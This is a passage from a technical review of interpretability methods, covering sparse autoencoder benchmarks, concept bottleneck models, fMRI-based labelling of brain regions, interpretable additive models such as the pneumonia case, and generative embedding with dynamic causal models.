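If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a network uses, their features should be good at detecting those concepts and at controlling what the network does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. It took 500 concepts from existing automatic labels of autoencoder features and used another language model to write texts with and without each concept.

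In the detection test, a method has to tell the two kinds of text apart. In the steering test, the researchers push the model's activations along a feature's direction while the model answers an unrelated request. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

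One competing method, the difference in means, averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It needs only a few dozen examples of each kind. Another method was to prompt a language model, either to detect the concept in a text or to include the concept in its answer.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
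|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The features were poor at detecting the concepts named in their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the example texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most concepts therefore had a fairly good feature, but it often wasn't the one with the matching label. They accept that the automatic labels are part of the problem, since these tend to name particular words and miss more abstract ideas. However, better labels would not close the gap in steering, because the features chosen with examples were slightly worse at it. A feature can therefore detect a concept well without giving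 control over it. The detection test was also fairly easy, as simple word counts did almost as well as the best features.

Smith and colleagues chose a harder task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a language model. They trained detectors on one set of requests and tested them on others with different wording and new tricks for disguising harmful requests. They expected detectors based on a few autoencoder features to have an advantage, because a detector with few inputs should be less likely to fit irrelevant patterns. An ordinary linear classifier on all the activations was almost perfect on the new requests, with an AUC above 0.999. A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear classifier on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about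 half the gap.

The team decided to give such research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues point out that their result is hard to interpret. The autoencoder may have missed the concept of harmful intent, or the language model may not represent it as a single concept, leaving no such feature to find. But a linear classifier also did worse when trained on the reconstruction than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

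Unlike a detector for a known concept, labelled features can draw attention to something nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, and they corrected this before running the comparison. Even this advantage may be small, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods.

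Jørgensen and Hansen partly defend sparse autoencoders. They suspected that the autoencoders had done poorly in AxBench because of their labels, so they replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each tag, such as "baseball", they looked for a feature that was active in posts with the tag and inactive in posts without it. They used the 50 best matches from each site to steer one of the Gemma models. After setting the chosen feature to a new value, they added the reconstruction error, x − x̂, back to the activations so that nothing else would change.

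For several of the websites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a small part of the model, did in AxBench, but not as well as asking the model to mention the concept. Although the match between feature and tag in the posts is only a correlation, most of the selected features did influence the model in the direction the tag suggested. This is good evidence that some features are labelled accurately. It is weaker evidence about a typical feature, because the method keeps only the best matches, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the existing labels. The method also requires a set of tagged texts, so it loses some of the appeal of automated labelling.

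### Building the labels into the network

With a concept bottleneck, people choose the concepts before the network is trained, instead of labeling its features afterwards. One part of the network converts the input into a score for each concept, and a second part predicts the output from these scores alone. In 2020 Koh and colleagues used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify bird species, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. For the knees, the concepts were signs that a radiologist looks for, such as bone spurs.

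The two parts can learn together by minimising

L = L_output + λL_concepts

L_output is the error of the final prediction, and L_concepts is the error of the concept scores compared with human annotations. If λ is zero, training does not make the scores match the concepts they are named after. With a very high λ, the network learns to score the concepts accurately even if this makes the final prediction worse. The two parts can also be trained separately, the first on the annotations and the second on the correct concept values.

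A built-in label, unlike one added later, provides a standard for judging whether the feature's score is correct. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and see whether there is a bone spur. If the network has mistaken a shadow for one, the radiologist can change the score from 1 to 0, and the second part will compute a new grade.

This takes a lot of annotation, because someone has to record every concept for the training images. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, note that training a network to predict and explain at the same time may require correct explanations as well as correct outputs. They also find that methods applied after training are the most common in medical imaging.

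Simulations can sometimes provide the annotations. The recurrent network described earlier, which tracks a person's learning parameters from trial to trial, was trained on simulated learners whose true parameters the researchers knew. Nobody could have annotated these parameters for real people. But the labels are valid only for people who learn roughly the way the simulated learners do.

The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, 100 patients might have the same values on every concept, while only 70 of them have a severe condition. The second part of the network receives the same input for all 100, so it makes the same prediction for each and is wrong at least 30 times. An unrestricted network might use some other detail of the image to tell the two groups apart. More training data would not recover the bottleneck's lost accuracy, because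 the loss is an approximation error.

A network that learns both parts together may get around this restriction through leakage, where the concept scores carry information not covered by their labels. Suppose the severity of a condition depends on bone spurs and inflammation, but the annotators recorded only bone spurs. For knees with a spur, the network can give a score of 0.95 with inflammation and 0.85 without it. A person who reads every score above 0.5 as "spur present" will find no errors, but the second part of the network can use the difference to detect inflammation.

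Such scores can lower the total training loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, a correct score of 0.85 gives a loss 0.11 higher than one of 0.95. If half the knees with spurs have no inflammation, L_concepts rises by an average of about 0.056 across all knees with spurs. With λ = 1, leakage therefore lowers the total loss if it reduces the average L_output for knees with spurs by more than 0.056. A network that goes from guessing to near certainty about an outcome with two equally likely values reduces its output loss by almost 0.69.

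Leakage makes the bottleneck look more accurate than its concepts allow. It also makes corrections unreliable. If a radiologist raises a score from 0.85 to 0.95 to express more confidence that there is a spur, the second part of the network treats the knee as inflamed. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the second part removes both this difference and the extra accuracy.

Some designs deliberately let the additional information through by placing unlabelled units beside the concepts, as a side channel to the second part of the network. With enough of these units, the network can predict as well as an unrestricted one because it is no longer limited to the listed concepts. However, the labelled part may then explain very little. If the network computes severity as 0.2 times the bone spur score plus 0.8 times an unlabelled unit, correcting the spur score from 1 to 0 changes the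 result by only 0.2, and nobody can say what the unlabelled unit stands for. If removing the side channel greatly reduces accuracy, most of the explanation is missing.

For these reasons, a built-in explanation can be wrong. Rahman and colleagues reviewed about 409 neuroimaging studies and conclude that researchers still need to validate such explanations after training.

### Testing a label in the brain

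Neuroscientists also want labels for parts of the brain, and they can test a label with a new experiment. Antonello, Singh, Huth and others did this for language in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024). They started from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of stories. An fMRI scanner measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, in small cubes of the brain called voxels.

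They first built an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response from a stimulus. They fed the words of the stories into a language model and used linear regression to predict each voxel's activity from the language model's activations. For many voxels, the correlation between predicted and actual responses to held-out stories was above 0.7. The encoding model was accurate but opaque, because each voxel's prediction was a weighted sum of activations that had no meaning for a human reader.

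To label a voxel, Antonello and colleagues ran a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words through its encoding model and picked those with the highest predicted responses. A language model summarised these phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation". It then wrote sentences to fit the summary, and the researchers checked that the encoding model predicted a strong response to them. Up to this point, the procedure is close to automated labelling and shows only that the label fits the encoding model.

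The next step was to test the labels in the brain. A language model wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's label, and the same three people read them in the scanner. If "food preparation" is a correct label for a voxel, that voxel should respond more to the paragraph about food preparation than to the others.

The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase across all 51 was about 0.2 standard deviations, and the increase was statistically significant in each person. This was modest compared with the largest increase the researchers thought attainable, 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations for most voxels. Many voxels also responded to paragraphs with related labels, such as directions and locations. Antonello and colleagues therefore treat the labels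 as hypotheses about what increases a voxel's response, rather than as the voxel's only meaning.

The method also worked for larger regions that neuroscientists already knew. It found the label "body parts" for an area that responds to bodies, and "scenes and settings" for one that responds to places. Three of the regions respond to places, and each responded to the stories written for the other two. The researchers then searched for labels that would activate one of these regions and suppress the other two. They succeeded with "location names" for the retrosplenial cortex and "unappetizing foods" for the parahippocampal place area, but failed for the occipital place area. Theories of a place area are unlikely to have suggested "unappetizing foods". The label distinguishes the region from the other two place regions, but doesn't explain what the region is for.

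In the prefrontal cortex, the researchers used the method to look for small regions that nobody had described. They divided it into 582 candidate regions in one person and 535 in another, then kept those with the most stable labels, 73 in the first person and 128 in the second. Of these, 47 responded significantly to the new stories in the first person, but only 21 did in the second. Both people had regions in similar places for dialogue, times of day, measurements and phrases about recognising someone. These are leads from only two brains, and the low success rate in the second person is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

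Antonello and colleagues checked whether the unsuccessful paragraphs had strayed from their labels and found that they had not. The encoding models had also predicted strong responses to most of them. The researchers concluded that the fault lay mainly in the encoding models, which could predict responses to held-out stories well and still be wrong about what a voxel responds to. Disagreement between encoding models was one sign of trouble available in advance, since the labels worked better for voxels on which the original model agreed with a second one built from a different language model.

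Even a label that passes the test may be too narrow or too broad. One voxel was labeled "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think it more plausibly responds to something more general, such as social gatherings. A story about birthdays would activate it either way, so the researchers would need stories about gatherings without birthdays to decide between the two labels. Even a correct label describes only what a piece of brain tissue responds to, not how its cells produce the response.

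### Predicting brain activity from yes-or-no questions

Similar recordings can also be used to fit a model whose features are labeled from the start. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the language model's activations with answers to questions such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and a linear regression predicts each voxel's response from the answers.

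GPT-4 proposed 674 questions. Some prompts called for its knowledge of neuroscience, and others included examples from the stories. Two smaller language models then answered every question for each stretch of ten words. This is in effect a concept bottleneck with language models as the annotators. These models answered without access to the brain recordings, so they could not learn to encode hidden information about the recordings in their answers.

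The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.116 across about 100,000 voxels throughout the brain. This average is far below the correlations for the best voxels because it includes many voxels that presumably respond little to stories. The average was 26 per cent higher than for an established interpretable model, whose 985 features record how often a word occurs together with particular other words, and 5 per cent higher than for a model built on the activations of BERT, an older language model. It was 7 per cent lower than for the best model built on activations from the newer LLaMA family.

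Most of the questions could be dropped. For one participant, a model with only 29 questions reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for the older 985-feature model and about 0.136 for the full set of questions. A reader can quickly read all 29 questions and look up each one's weight in any part of the brain. The question about whether a sentence describes a physical environment had high weights in areas known to respond to places, and the question about grammatical complexity had high weights in the language network.

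Answering 674 questions for every stretch of text takes a great deal of computing, so Benara and colleagues trained a single smaller network to give all the answers at once. Its answers matched the originals 88.5 per cent of the time, and the brain predictions were only slightly worse. Using the network's probability of a yes instead of a plain yes or no improved the predictions slightly, raising the correlation from 0.111 to 0.113. The probabilities may reflect justified doubt about borderline sentences. They might also carry information that the question does not mention, as in leakage, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

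The language models may also give wrong answers, so that a feature does not measure what it is meant to measure. Anyone can check this by reading a sample of the sentences. It is harder to tell whether a brain region responds to what a highly weighted question describes. In ordinary stories, place names and directions tend to occur together, so a region that responds to only one of them may appear to respond to both. New stories that separate the two can show which one drives the response, and Antonello and colleagues point out that their method for writing such stories works with any hypothesis, whatever its source.

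The choice between the two approaches depends on which drawbacks a laboratory can better accept. Generative causal testing keeps the more accurate encoding model, but each label requires additional scanner time, and 10 of the 51 voxels did not respond as expected from their labels. The yes-or-no questions make the entire model readable but lower predictive accuracy by about 7 per cent, and researchers can replace a badly worded label without searching the network for a new one.

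## When does a simpler model predict as well?

The second strategy replaces a complicated model with one that people can read directly. Additive models are a common choice for data in tables, because each variable can have its own curve showing what it adds to the prediction. Brain scans, sequences of choices and recordings from single neurons need other kinds of simple model.

### Additive models and the pneumonia case

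In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used an additive model to predict whether patients with pneumonia would die:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the probability of death and b is a constant. Each f_j is the curve for one variable, such as age. Each f_ij covers a pair of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a heat map can display it. Age and cancer are one such pair. Among patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, but among those with cancer, it is highest in the youngest.

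A total of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of death of about 10 per cent, close to the average in the data. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If a patient has both and the other terms cancel out, the total is at least −0.85 and the probability of death is at least about 30 per cent. A reader can check this calculation by looking up each value on its graph.

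The researchers wanted to revisit a project from the mid-1990s that had compared ways of deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method learned if-then rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below average. A hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have put them in danger. The project team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. The team knew how to correct it but feared that the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, so it chose logistic regression for use with patients.

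Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They fitted the models to 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the rest.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.857 |

The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model came close to matching them. Most of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of its curves. Its AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the age bands and other ranges that doctors had defined for logistic regression.

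The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the pattern was visible on a graph. A doctor can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody on the 1990s project had noticed either pattern.

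Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care. Correcting the asthma term makes the model safer to use but probably slightly less accurate on these data.

### Proving which variables settle a prediction

The graphs describe the entire model, but a doctor may want a short reason for one prediction. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study sufficient explanations for neural additive models, in which a small neural network computes each term. A set of variables is sufficient if no permitted change in the other variables can alter the classification while those in the set keep their actual values. They aim to find the smallest such set and prove that it is sufficient.

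Finding a sufficient explanation is fairly easy when the model has no interactions. Suppose a patient's score is 1.0 and any positive score means "high risk". Four variables could lower the score by at most 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If none of them is fixed, the score could fall by 1.8, which would change the classification. If the first is fixed, the other three can lower the score by only 0.9 in total, so the score stays positive. The first variable alone is therefore a sufficient explanation. A computer only has to find the worst case for each variable's curve and sort the results.

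Interactions complicate this because one variable can appear in several terms. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, one term is −2 when a variable is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while a second term is 3 when the variable is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, but adding the two worst cases gives −4. The researchers prove that when terms can combine some fixed number of variables, finding the smallest sufficient set can be as hard as it is for an unrestricted neural network. The proof does not establish whether this is true when terms combine only two variables.

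The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions divide the variables into small groups with no links between them. On nine tabular datasets, a method that uses this structure found smaller explanations than two methods that drop one variable at a time. On a credit dataset, its explanations used an average of 21 per cent of the variables, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for the other two methods. Allowing larger interactions can improve accuracy, but it makes the search harder. On bicycle rental data, raising the limit from two variables per interaction to four increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, but the search had much more trouble finishing.

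In these experiments, the proofs covered only small changes in the variables left free. They also concern only the model's behaviour. Even if someone proved that a history of asthma was enough to produce a "low risk" prediction, the prediction would still be dangerous for the patient.

### Linear and deep models of brain scans

Deep networks improved image recognition so much that many neuroscientists expected similar gains with brain scans. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, tested this with scans from 9,300 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared linear models, kernel models (which can fit some curved relationships) and deep networks on training sets of up to 8,000 people. For comparison, they also ran the models on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

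With 8,000 training pictures, convolutional networks recognised 98.6 per cent of the digits and logistic regression about 90 per cent. On brain scans, the two were about equally accurate at assigning people to one of ten groups defined by age and sex, where random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. From a horizontal slice of the brain, logistic regression was right 36.1 per cent of the time and a convolutional network 34.7 per cent. Schulz and colleagues found the same pattern for fluid intelligence, household income and household size. They also found that a prize-winning network that uses the whole three-dimensional scan explained 61 per cent of the variance in age, the same as a linear model.

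Schulz and colleagues tentatively suggest that noise is the reason. When they added increasing amounts of noise to a compressed version of the digits, the advantage of the kernel models over the linear ones shrank until it vanished. Noise blurs a curved boundary between two groups, and with enough noise a straight line separates them about as well as a curve. The linear models also kept improving as the sample grew to 8,000 people, so larger datasets might reveal curved relationships that these datasets could not.

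In the same year, Tong He, Kong and colleagues published *Deep neural networks and kernel regression achieve comparable accuracies for functional connectivity prediction of behavior and demographics*, which used data from almost 10,000 people in UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project. The study predicted behavior and demographics from functional connectivity, a table of correlations between the activity of different brain regions during a scan. Three types of deep network performed about as well as kernel ridge regression, which predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity.

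Other results depended on what the researchers were predicting. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* reports that one convolutional network was best at predicting sex, while elastic net, a linear method that keeps its weights small, was best at predicting neuroticism. The two predicted fluid intelligence equally well. The researchers could not tune the networks for each of the hundreds of versions of the connectivity data, which may have put the networks at a disadvantage.

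Since then, several groups have pretrained much larger models on collections of unlabelled scans, so that the models learn general patterns before being trained on any scores. *Large Connectome Model* (2025) lists four of these, with 67 million to 1.2 billion parameters. But *Flattening the Connectome Spectrum* (Marraffini, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that kernel ridge regression on connectivity still predicted individual traits more accurately than any of the six published models tested.

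Marraffini and colleagues then improved the regression by changing only its input. A connectivity matrix is a sum of patterns, each multiplied by a number called its eigenvalue. A few patterns have such large eigenvalues that they dominate the comparison between people, although the weaker patterns also differ from person to person. The researchers raised every eigenvalue to the power of 0.35, which reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest from about 100,000 to about 50. The correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores rose from 0.543 to 0.627 in young adults from the Human Connectome Project, and from 0.348 to 0.432 in a second dataset. The second result is the stronger evidence, because the researchers had chosen the exponent using the first dataset.

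Pretraining has been more useful where data are scarce. Marraffini and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the similarities between people's adjusted matrices from short excerpts of their scans. The network matched the best published models with about a tenth of the parameters, and it beat regression on connectivity for short scans and small groups.

In *BrainPFN*, Barbano and Wassermann (2026) gave about 7,700 real connectivity matrices invented scores, calculated with the kind of function that kernel ridge regression fits, plus noise. They trained a network on about a billion of these examples to predict a new person's score from a few people whose scores are known, without refitting. With 20 or fewer people, the network predicted better on average than ridge regression in all four datasets they tested, though the average covers only the 85 measures that at least one model could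 predict to some extent.

The invented scores came from the same family of functions, so this does not suggest that connectivity and behaviour have a complicated relationship that regression misses. More likely, the network learned which functions in that family are plausible, and so makes fewer errors when there is little data to choose between them. That could help in practice, because about 90 per cent of roughly 1,000 public fMRI datasets contain fewer than 100 people. Independent groups still need to repeat these comparisons, because Barbano and Wassermann also co-wrote the study by Marraffini and colleagues.

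### Recurrent networks with one or two units

With brain scans, the simple model was often as accurate as the deep one from the start. But Q-learning predicted choices worse than the recurrent network of Dezfouli and colleagues, so a simpler replacement has to keep what the network learned. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks to the choices of individual animals and people to see how small a network can be and still predict well. Networks with one to four units often predicted better than classical learning models, and as well as larger networks.

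A layer of the type described earlier has 520 weights with ten cells but only 16 with one. A one-cell network also carries only one number from each trial to the next, so a single graph can show its entire memory. The horizontal axis shows the log odds of choosing A before a trial, and the vertical axis shows how much the trial changes them. The graph has one curve for each of the four possible events: choosing A or B, with or without a reward.

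Suppose that a simple theory has one preference, L, equal to the log odds of choosing A. Each time A earns a reward, L moves 30 per cent of the way towards 3:

change in L = 0.3 × (3 − L)

On the graph, this is a straight line. The change is 0.9 when L is 0, 0.3 when L is 2, and zero when L is 3. The steepness of the line is the learning rate, and the line crosses zero at the preference that repeated rewards lead to.

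A fitted network's curve may have a different shape. If it is steep on the left and nearly flat on the right, the learning rate depends on the current preference, which a model with a constant learning rate cannot reproduce. If the curve for a rewarded choice of A dips below zero, a reward makes A less likely on the next trial, as it did for some participants in the study by Dezfouli and colleagues. The graph shows the preferences at which this happens, so a theorist knows which assumption to change.

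With two units, the network's state is a point on a plane. For each event, a researcher can draw arrows from many points to show where the state moves next. Q-learning also has two numbers, one value per option, so the researcher can compare its arrows in the same kind of plot. With three or four units, the state no longer fits on a flat graph, and the researcher has to look at slices or projections.

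Ji-An and colleagues also use these networks to estimate how many variables an animal keeps track of. If adding a third unit does not improve predictions, two variables may be enough to describe the behaviour. With few trials, though, a third variable might have a real effect that is too small to improve the predictions.

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) take a different route in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*. They give the network several variables and penalise it for the information it carries from trial to trial. Each variable has to pass through a channel that adds noise, and training minimises

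prediction loss + λ × information carried

A common measure of the information in a value with mean μ and noise of standard deviation σ is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1, when the channel carries only noise. If μ is still 0 but σ is 0.1, it is about 1.8. With λ at 0.01, carrying the variable this precisely adds 0.018 to the loss on every trial, so the variable is worth keeping only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that. Variables that don't meet this threshold turn into noise, and the researcher can ignore them. Similar channels limit the information that goes into each variable's update, so the update rules are also simpler to plot.

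Miller and colleagues first tested the method on artificial choices from known learning models, and the networks recovered the form of those models. They then fitted it to rats' choices in a bandit task and obtained simple models that make testable predictions about the brain. If λ is too high, training removes variables the animal uses, and if it is too low, unnecessary ones remain. Comparing predictive accuracy at several values of λ shows how much each simplification reduces it.

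### Training a small model on a large model's predictions

Even when a small accurate model exists, the available data may not be enough to find it. Distillation gets around this by using a large model as a teacher:

1. Fit the large model to the recordings.
2. Collect its predictions for many new inputs, for which no recordings exist.
3. Train the small model to reproduce these predictions.
4. Test the small model on real recordings that neither model has seen.

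The second step can provide as many training examples as the researcher wants, without the random variation in a real neuron's responses. This reduces the small model's estimation error but not its approximation error, and the small model may also copy the teacher's mistakes.

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) used distillation in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*. They recorded from neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, in macaques, and trained an ensemble of deep networks to predict the neurons' responses to images. The ensemble was about 50 per cent more accurate than commonly used models, which were built on networks trained for other visual tasks. The researchers then compressed the ensemble into compact models with about 5,000 times fewer parameters and equivalent accuracy.

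They also tested the compact models by using them to design images for the monkeys. Some images should produce the strongest possible response, and others were adversarial, where small changes should alter the response a great deal. The real neurons' preferences matched the models'. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on ordinary photographs, because the models had to predict the effect of images chosen to expose their errors.

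The compact models had similar filters in their early stages. They differed mainly in a later step, which combined the filters' outputs differently for each neuron. The researchers studied one neuron that detects dots and worked out a simple series of computations that could produce this preference. These computations would have been hard to trace through the ensemble's millions of parameters. They are still a hypothesis about the neuron, because real cells could produce the same responses with a different circuit.

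### Where simple models fall short

A model with a simple form can still be too large to read. Linear models become unwieldy when they have many nonzero coefficients (Sankaran, 2024, *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*). For example, a linear model of the connectivity between 400 brain regions has 79,800 weights, one for each pair of regions.

Caruana and colleagues had this problem with their second dataset, which they used to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The additive model was as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 compared with 0.784, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Instead of reading every graph, the researchers examined three patients and listed the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. One patient had been admitted to hospital 19 times in the past year, which makes a high predicted risk easy to understand.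 Such lists explain individual predictions, but a dangerous pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among thousands of graphs.

Correlated inputs also make a model's weights harder to interpret. If two brain regions are almost always active together, a model that gives them weights of 2 and 0 makes nearly the same predictions as one with weights of 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so we cannot tell from the data which region matters. Ridge regression tends to give them equal weights because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, while another method might keep only one region. These models are a small version of the Rashomon set, and their weights partly reflect the choice of method.

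The curves of an additive model have the same weakness. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and refitting the model would change the curves of correlated variables. This affects how one should repair the pneumonia model. Deleting the asthma term from the fitted model leaves the other curves unchanged, but if one removes asthma from the data and refits the model, a related variable, such as wheezing, might lower the predicted risk instead.

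Simple models also predict poorly when the inputs don't include the useful features, as with the raw pixels of a picture. Brain scans can present a similar problem. *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* compares models trained on data from 9,841 scans to predict a person's sex. A deep network that used the images was right 99.5 per cent of the time, while the simpler elastic net, which used summary measures of brain structure, was right 88.4 per cent of the time.

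That comparison changes both the model and its inputs. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, a linear model classified sex correctly in 98.0 per cent of people and a deep network in 98.9 per cent. The linear model's inputs were 1,024 principal components, which are patterns of variation across the whole scan. Most of the gap in the first comparison may therefore come from information that the summary measures leave out, and a linear model can recover much of that information from the images. But a weight on a whole-brain pattern is much harder to interpret than a weight on the volume of a named region.

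## Can a mechanistic model supply the inputs to a classifier?

To avoid having to interpret weights on whole-brain patterns, researchers can keep a simple linear classifier but give it inputs that already have a meaning. Generative embedding does this with a generative model, which describes how hidden causes, such as the influence of one brain region on another, produce the signals that a scanner records. It is the most direct union of theory-driven and data-driven models in psychiatry, and an example of the strategy of using richer models. Brodersen, Schofield and colleagues (2011), in *Generative Embedding for Model-Based Classification of fMRI Data*, set out the procedure for brain scans:

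1. Choose a few brain regions and write down a model of how they drive one another.
2. Fit the model to each person's scan, without using the diagnosis.
3. Describe each person by the fitted connection strengths.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers, for example to tell patients from healthy people.
5. Read the classifier's weights as statements about connections.

### Dynamic causal modelling

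The generative model in these studies is usually a dynamic causal model (DCM). Its central equation describes how activity in the regions changes over time:

dx/dt = (A + Σ u_j B_j)x + Cu

Here x lists the regions' activity levels and u lists the experimental inputs, such as whether a picture is on the screen or whether the task is hard. A contains the fixed connection strengths, with a separate number for each direction and one for each region's effect on itself. Each B_j describes how much input u_j strengthens or weakens the connections. C contains the inputs' direct effects on the regions.

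Suppose a visual region drives a prefrontal region with a strength of 0.4 during an easy task, and a harder task adds 0.3. Both regions have a self-connection of −1, so their activity dies away without input. If a picture drives the visual region with a strength of 1, activity there settles at 1. Activity in the prefrontal region then settles at 0.4 during the easy task and 0.7 during the hard one. The 0.4 belongs to A, the 0.3 to B and the picture's strength of 1 to C.

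An fMRI scanner does not measure x directly, so a DCM has a second part:

y = g(x) + noise

The function g converts neural activity into the signal the scanner should record, by modelling changes in blood flow, blood volume and oxygen. Fitting the model means searching for parameters that make the predicted signal match the recorded one. The search starts by assuming that connections are probably close to zero, and it produces an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for every parameter. Brodersen and colleagues gave the classifier only the estimates from A, B and C, because the blood-flow parameters are hard to separate from one another.

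Many other classifiers use functional connectivity, which is the correlation between activity in different regions. The correlation between two regions is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the visual region drives the prefrontal region or the reverse. The directed influences in a DCM are called effective connectivity.

### Aphasia after a stroke

Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on 26 healthy people and 11 people who had moderate aphasia, a language impairment, after a stroke. The participants listened to normal and reversed speech and judged whether the speaker was male or female. The model had 22 parameters and covered six auditory regions, three in each hemisphere, none of which the strokes had damaged. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between two groups.

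The researchers trained the classifier on 36 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of patients and the percentage of healthy people classified correctly. A classifier that always answered "healthy" would be right for 70 per cent of these participants, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50 per cent.

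| Inputs to the classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parameters of the full model | 98% |
| Parameters of a left-hemisphere model | 81% |
| Parameters of a model without feedback or links between hemispheres | 77% |
| Parameters of a right-hemisphere model | 59% |
| Correlations between the regions (three versions) | 70–83% |
| Activity within the regions (four versions) | 62–80% |

The full model classified 36 of the 37 people correctly, only four more than the 32 classified correctly using the best set of correlations. One of the activity-based methods also reduced each scan to 22 numbers, using principal components, but reached 80 per cent, so having few inputs does not by itself explain the full model's advantage. None of the three reduced models did better than the best set of correlations, so the advantage depended on having a good model.

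To find out which connections mattered, the researchers trained a second classifier to use as few parameters as possible. It consistently selected nine, and these alone gave the same 98 per cent accuracy. They included every connection from the right hemisphere to the left, but none in the other direction and none of the parameters for sound entering the auditory system. This suggests that the strokes had disturbed the transfer of speech information to the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language, and had left the early stages of hearing intact. A classifier based on correlations could not have found a difference between the two directions.

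Researchers often choose a region's exact location by finding voxels that respond to the task across the whole group. If the group includes the person left out for testing, that person's data have influenced the classifier's inputs, and the measured accuracy may be too high. The bias can be severe if the researchers choose voxels that differ between patients and controls. To avoid this, Brodersen and colleagues chose the voxels again for each test person and refitted every model, which required 37 × 37 = 1,369 fits. Choosing regions from an anatomical atlas also avoids the bias and needs only one fit per person.

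### Subgroups in schizophrenia

Brodersen and colleagues chose aphasia because doctors can diagnose it without a scanner, so the correct answers were certain. In *Dissecting psychiatric spectrum disorders by generative embedding*, Brodersen, Deserno and colleagues (2013) turned to schizophrenia, a diagnosis that may cover several different illnesses. They reanalysed scans of 41 patients and 42 healthy people, taken while they watched a series of numbers and pressed a button when a number matched the one two places earlier. Their model had three regions (visual, parietal and prefrontal) and 12 parameters.

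A classifier using these parameters reached a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for correlations and 55 per cent for activity. A clustering algorithm, which looks for groups without being told who has a diagnosis, found two clusters that matched patients and healthy people with a balanced score of 71 per cent.

When they clustered only the patients, the algorithm favoured three groups. The reported sizes are 9, 24 and 7, which leaves one patient unaccounted for. In the largest group, the harder task weakened the connection between the prefrontal and parietal regions and strengthened the one between the visual and prefrontal regions. In the two smaller groups, it strengthened both, but to different degrees.

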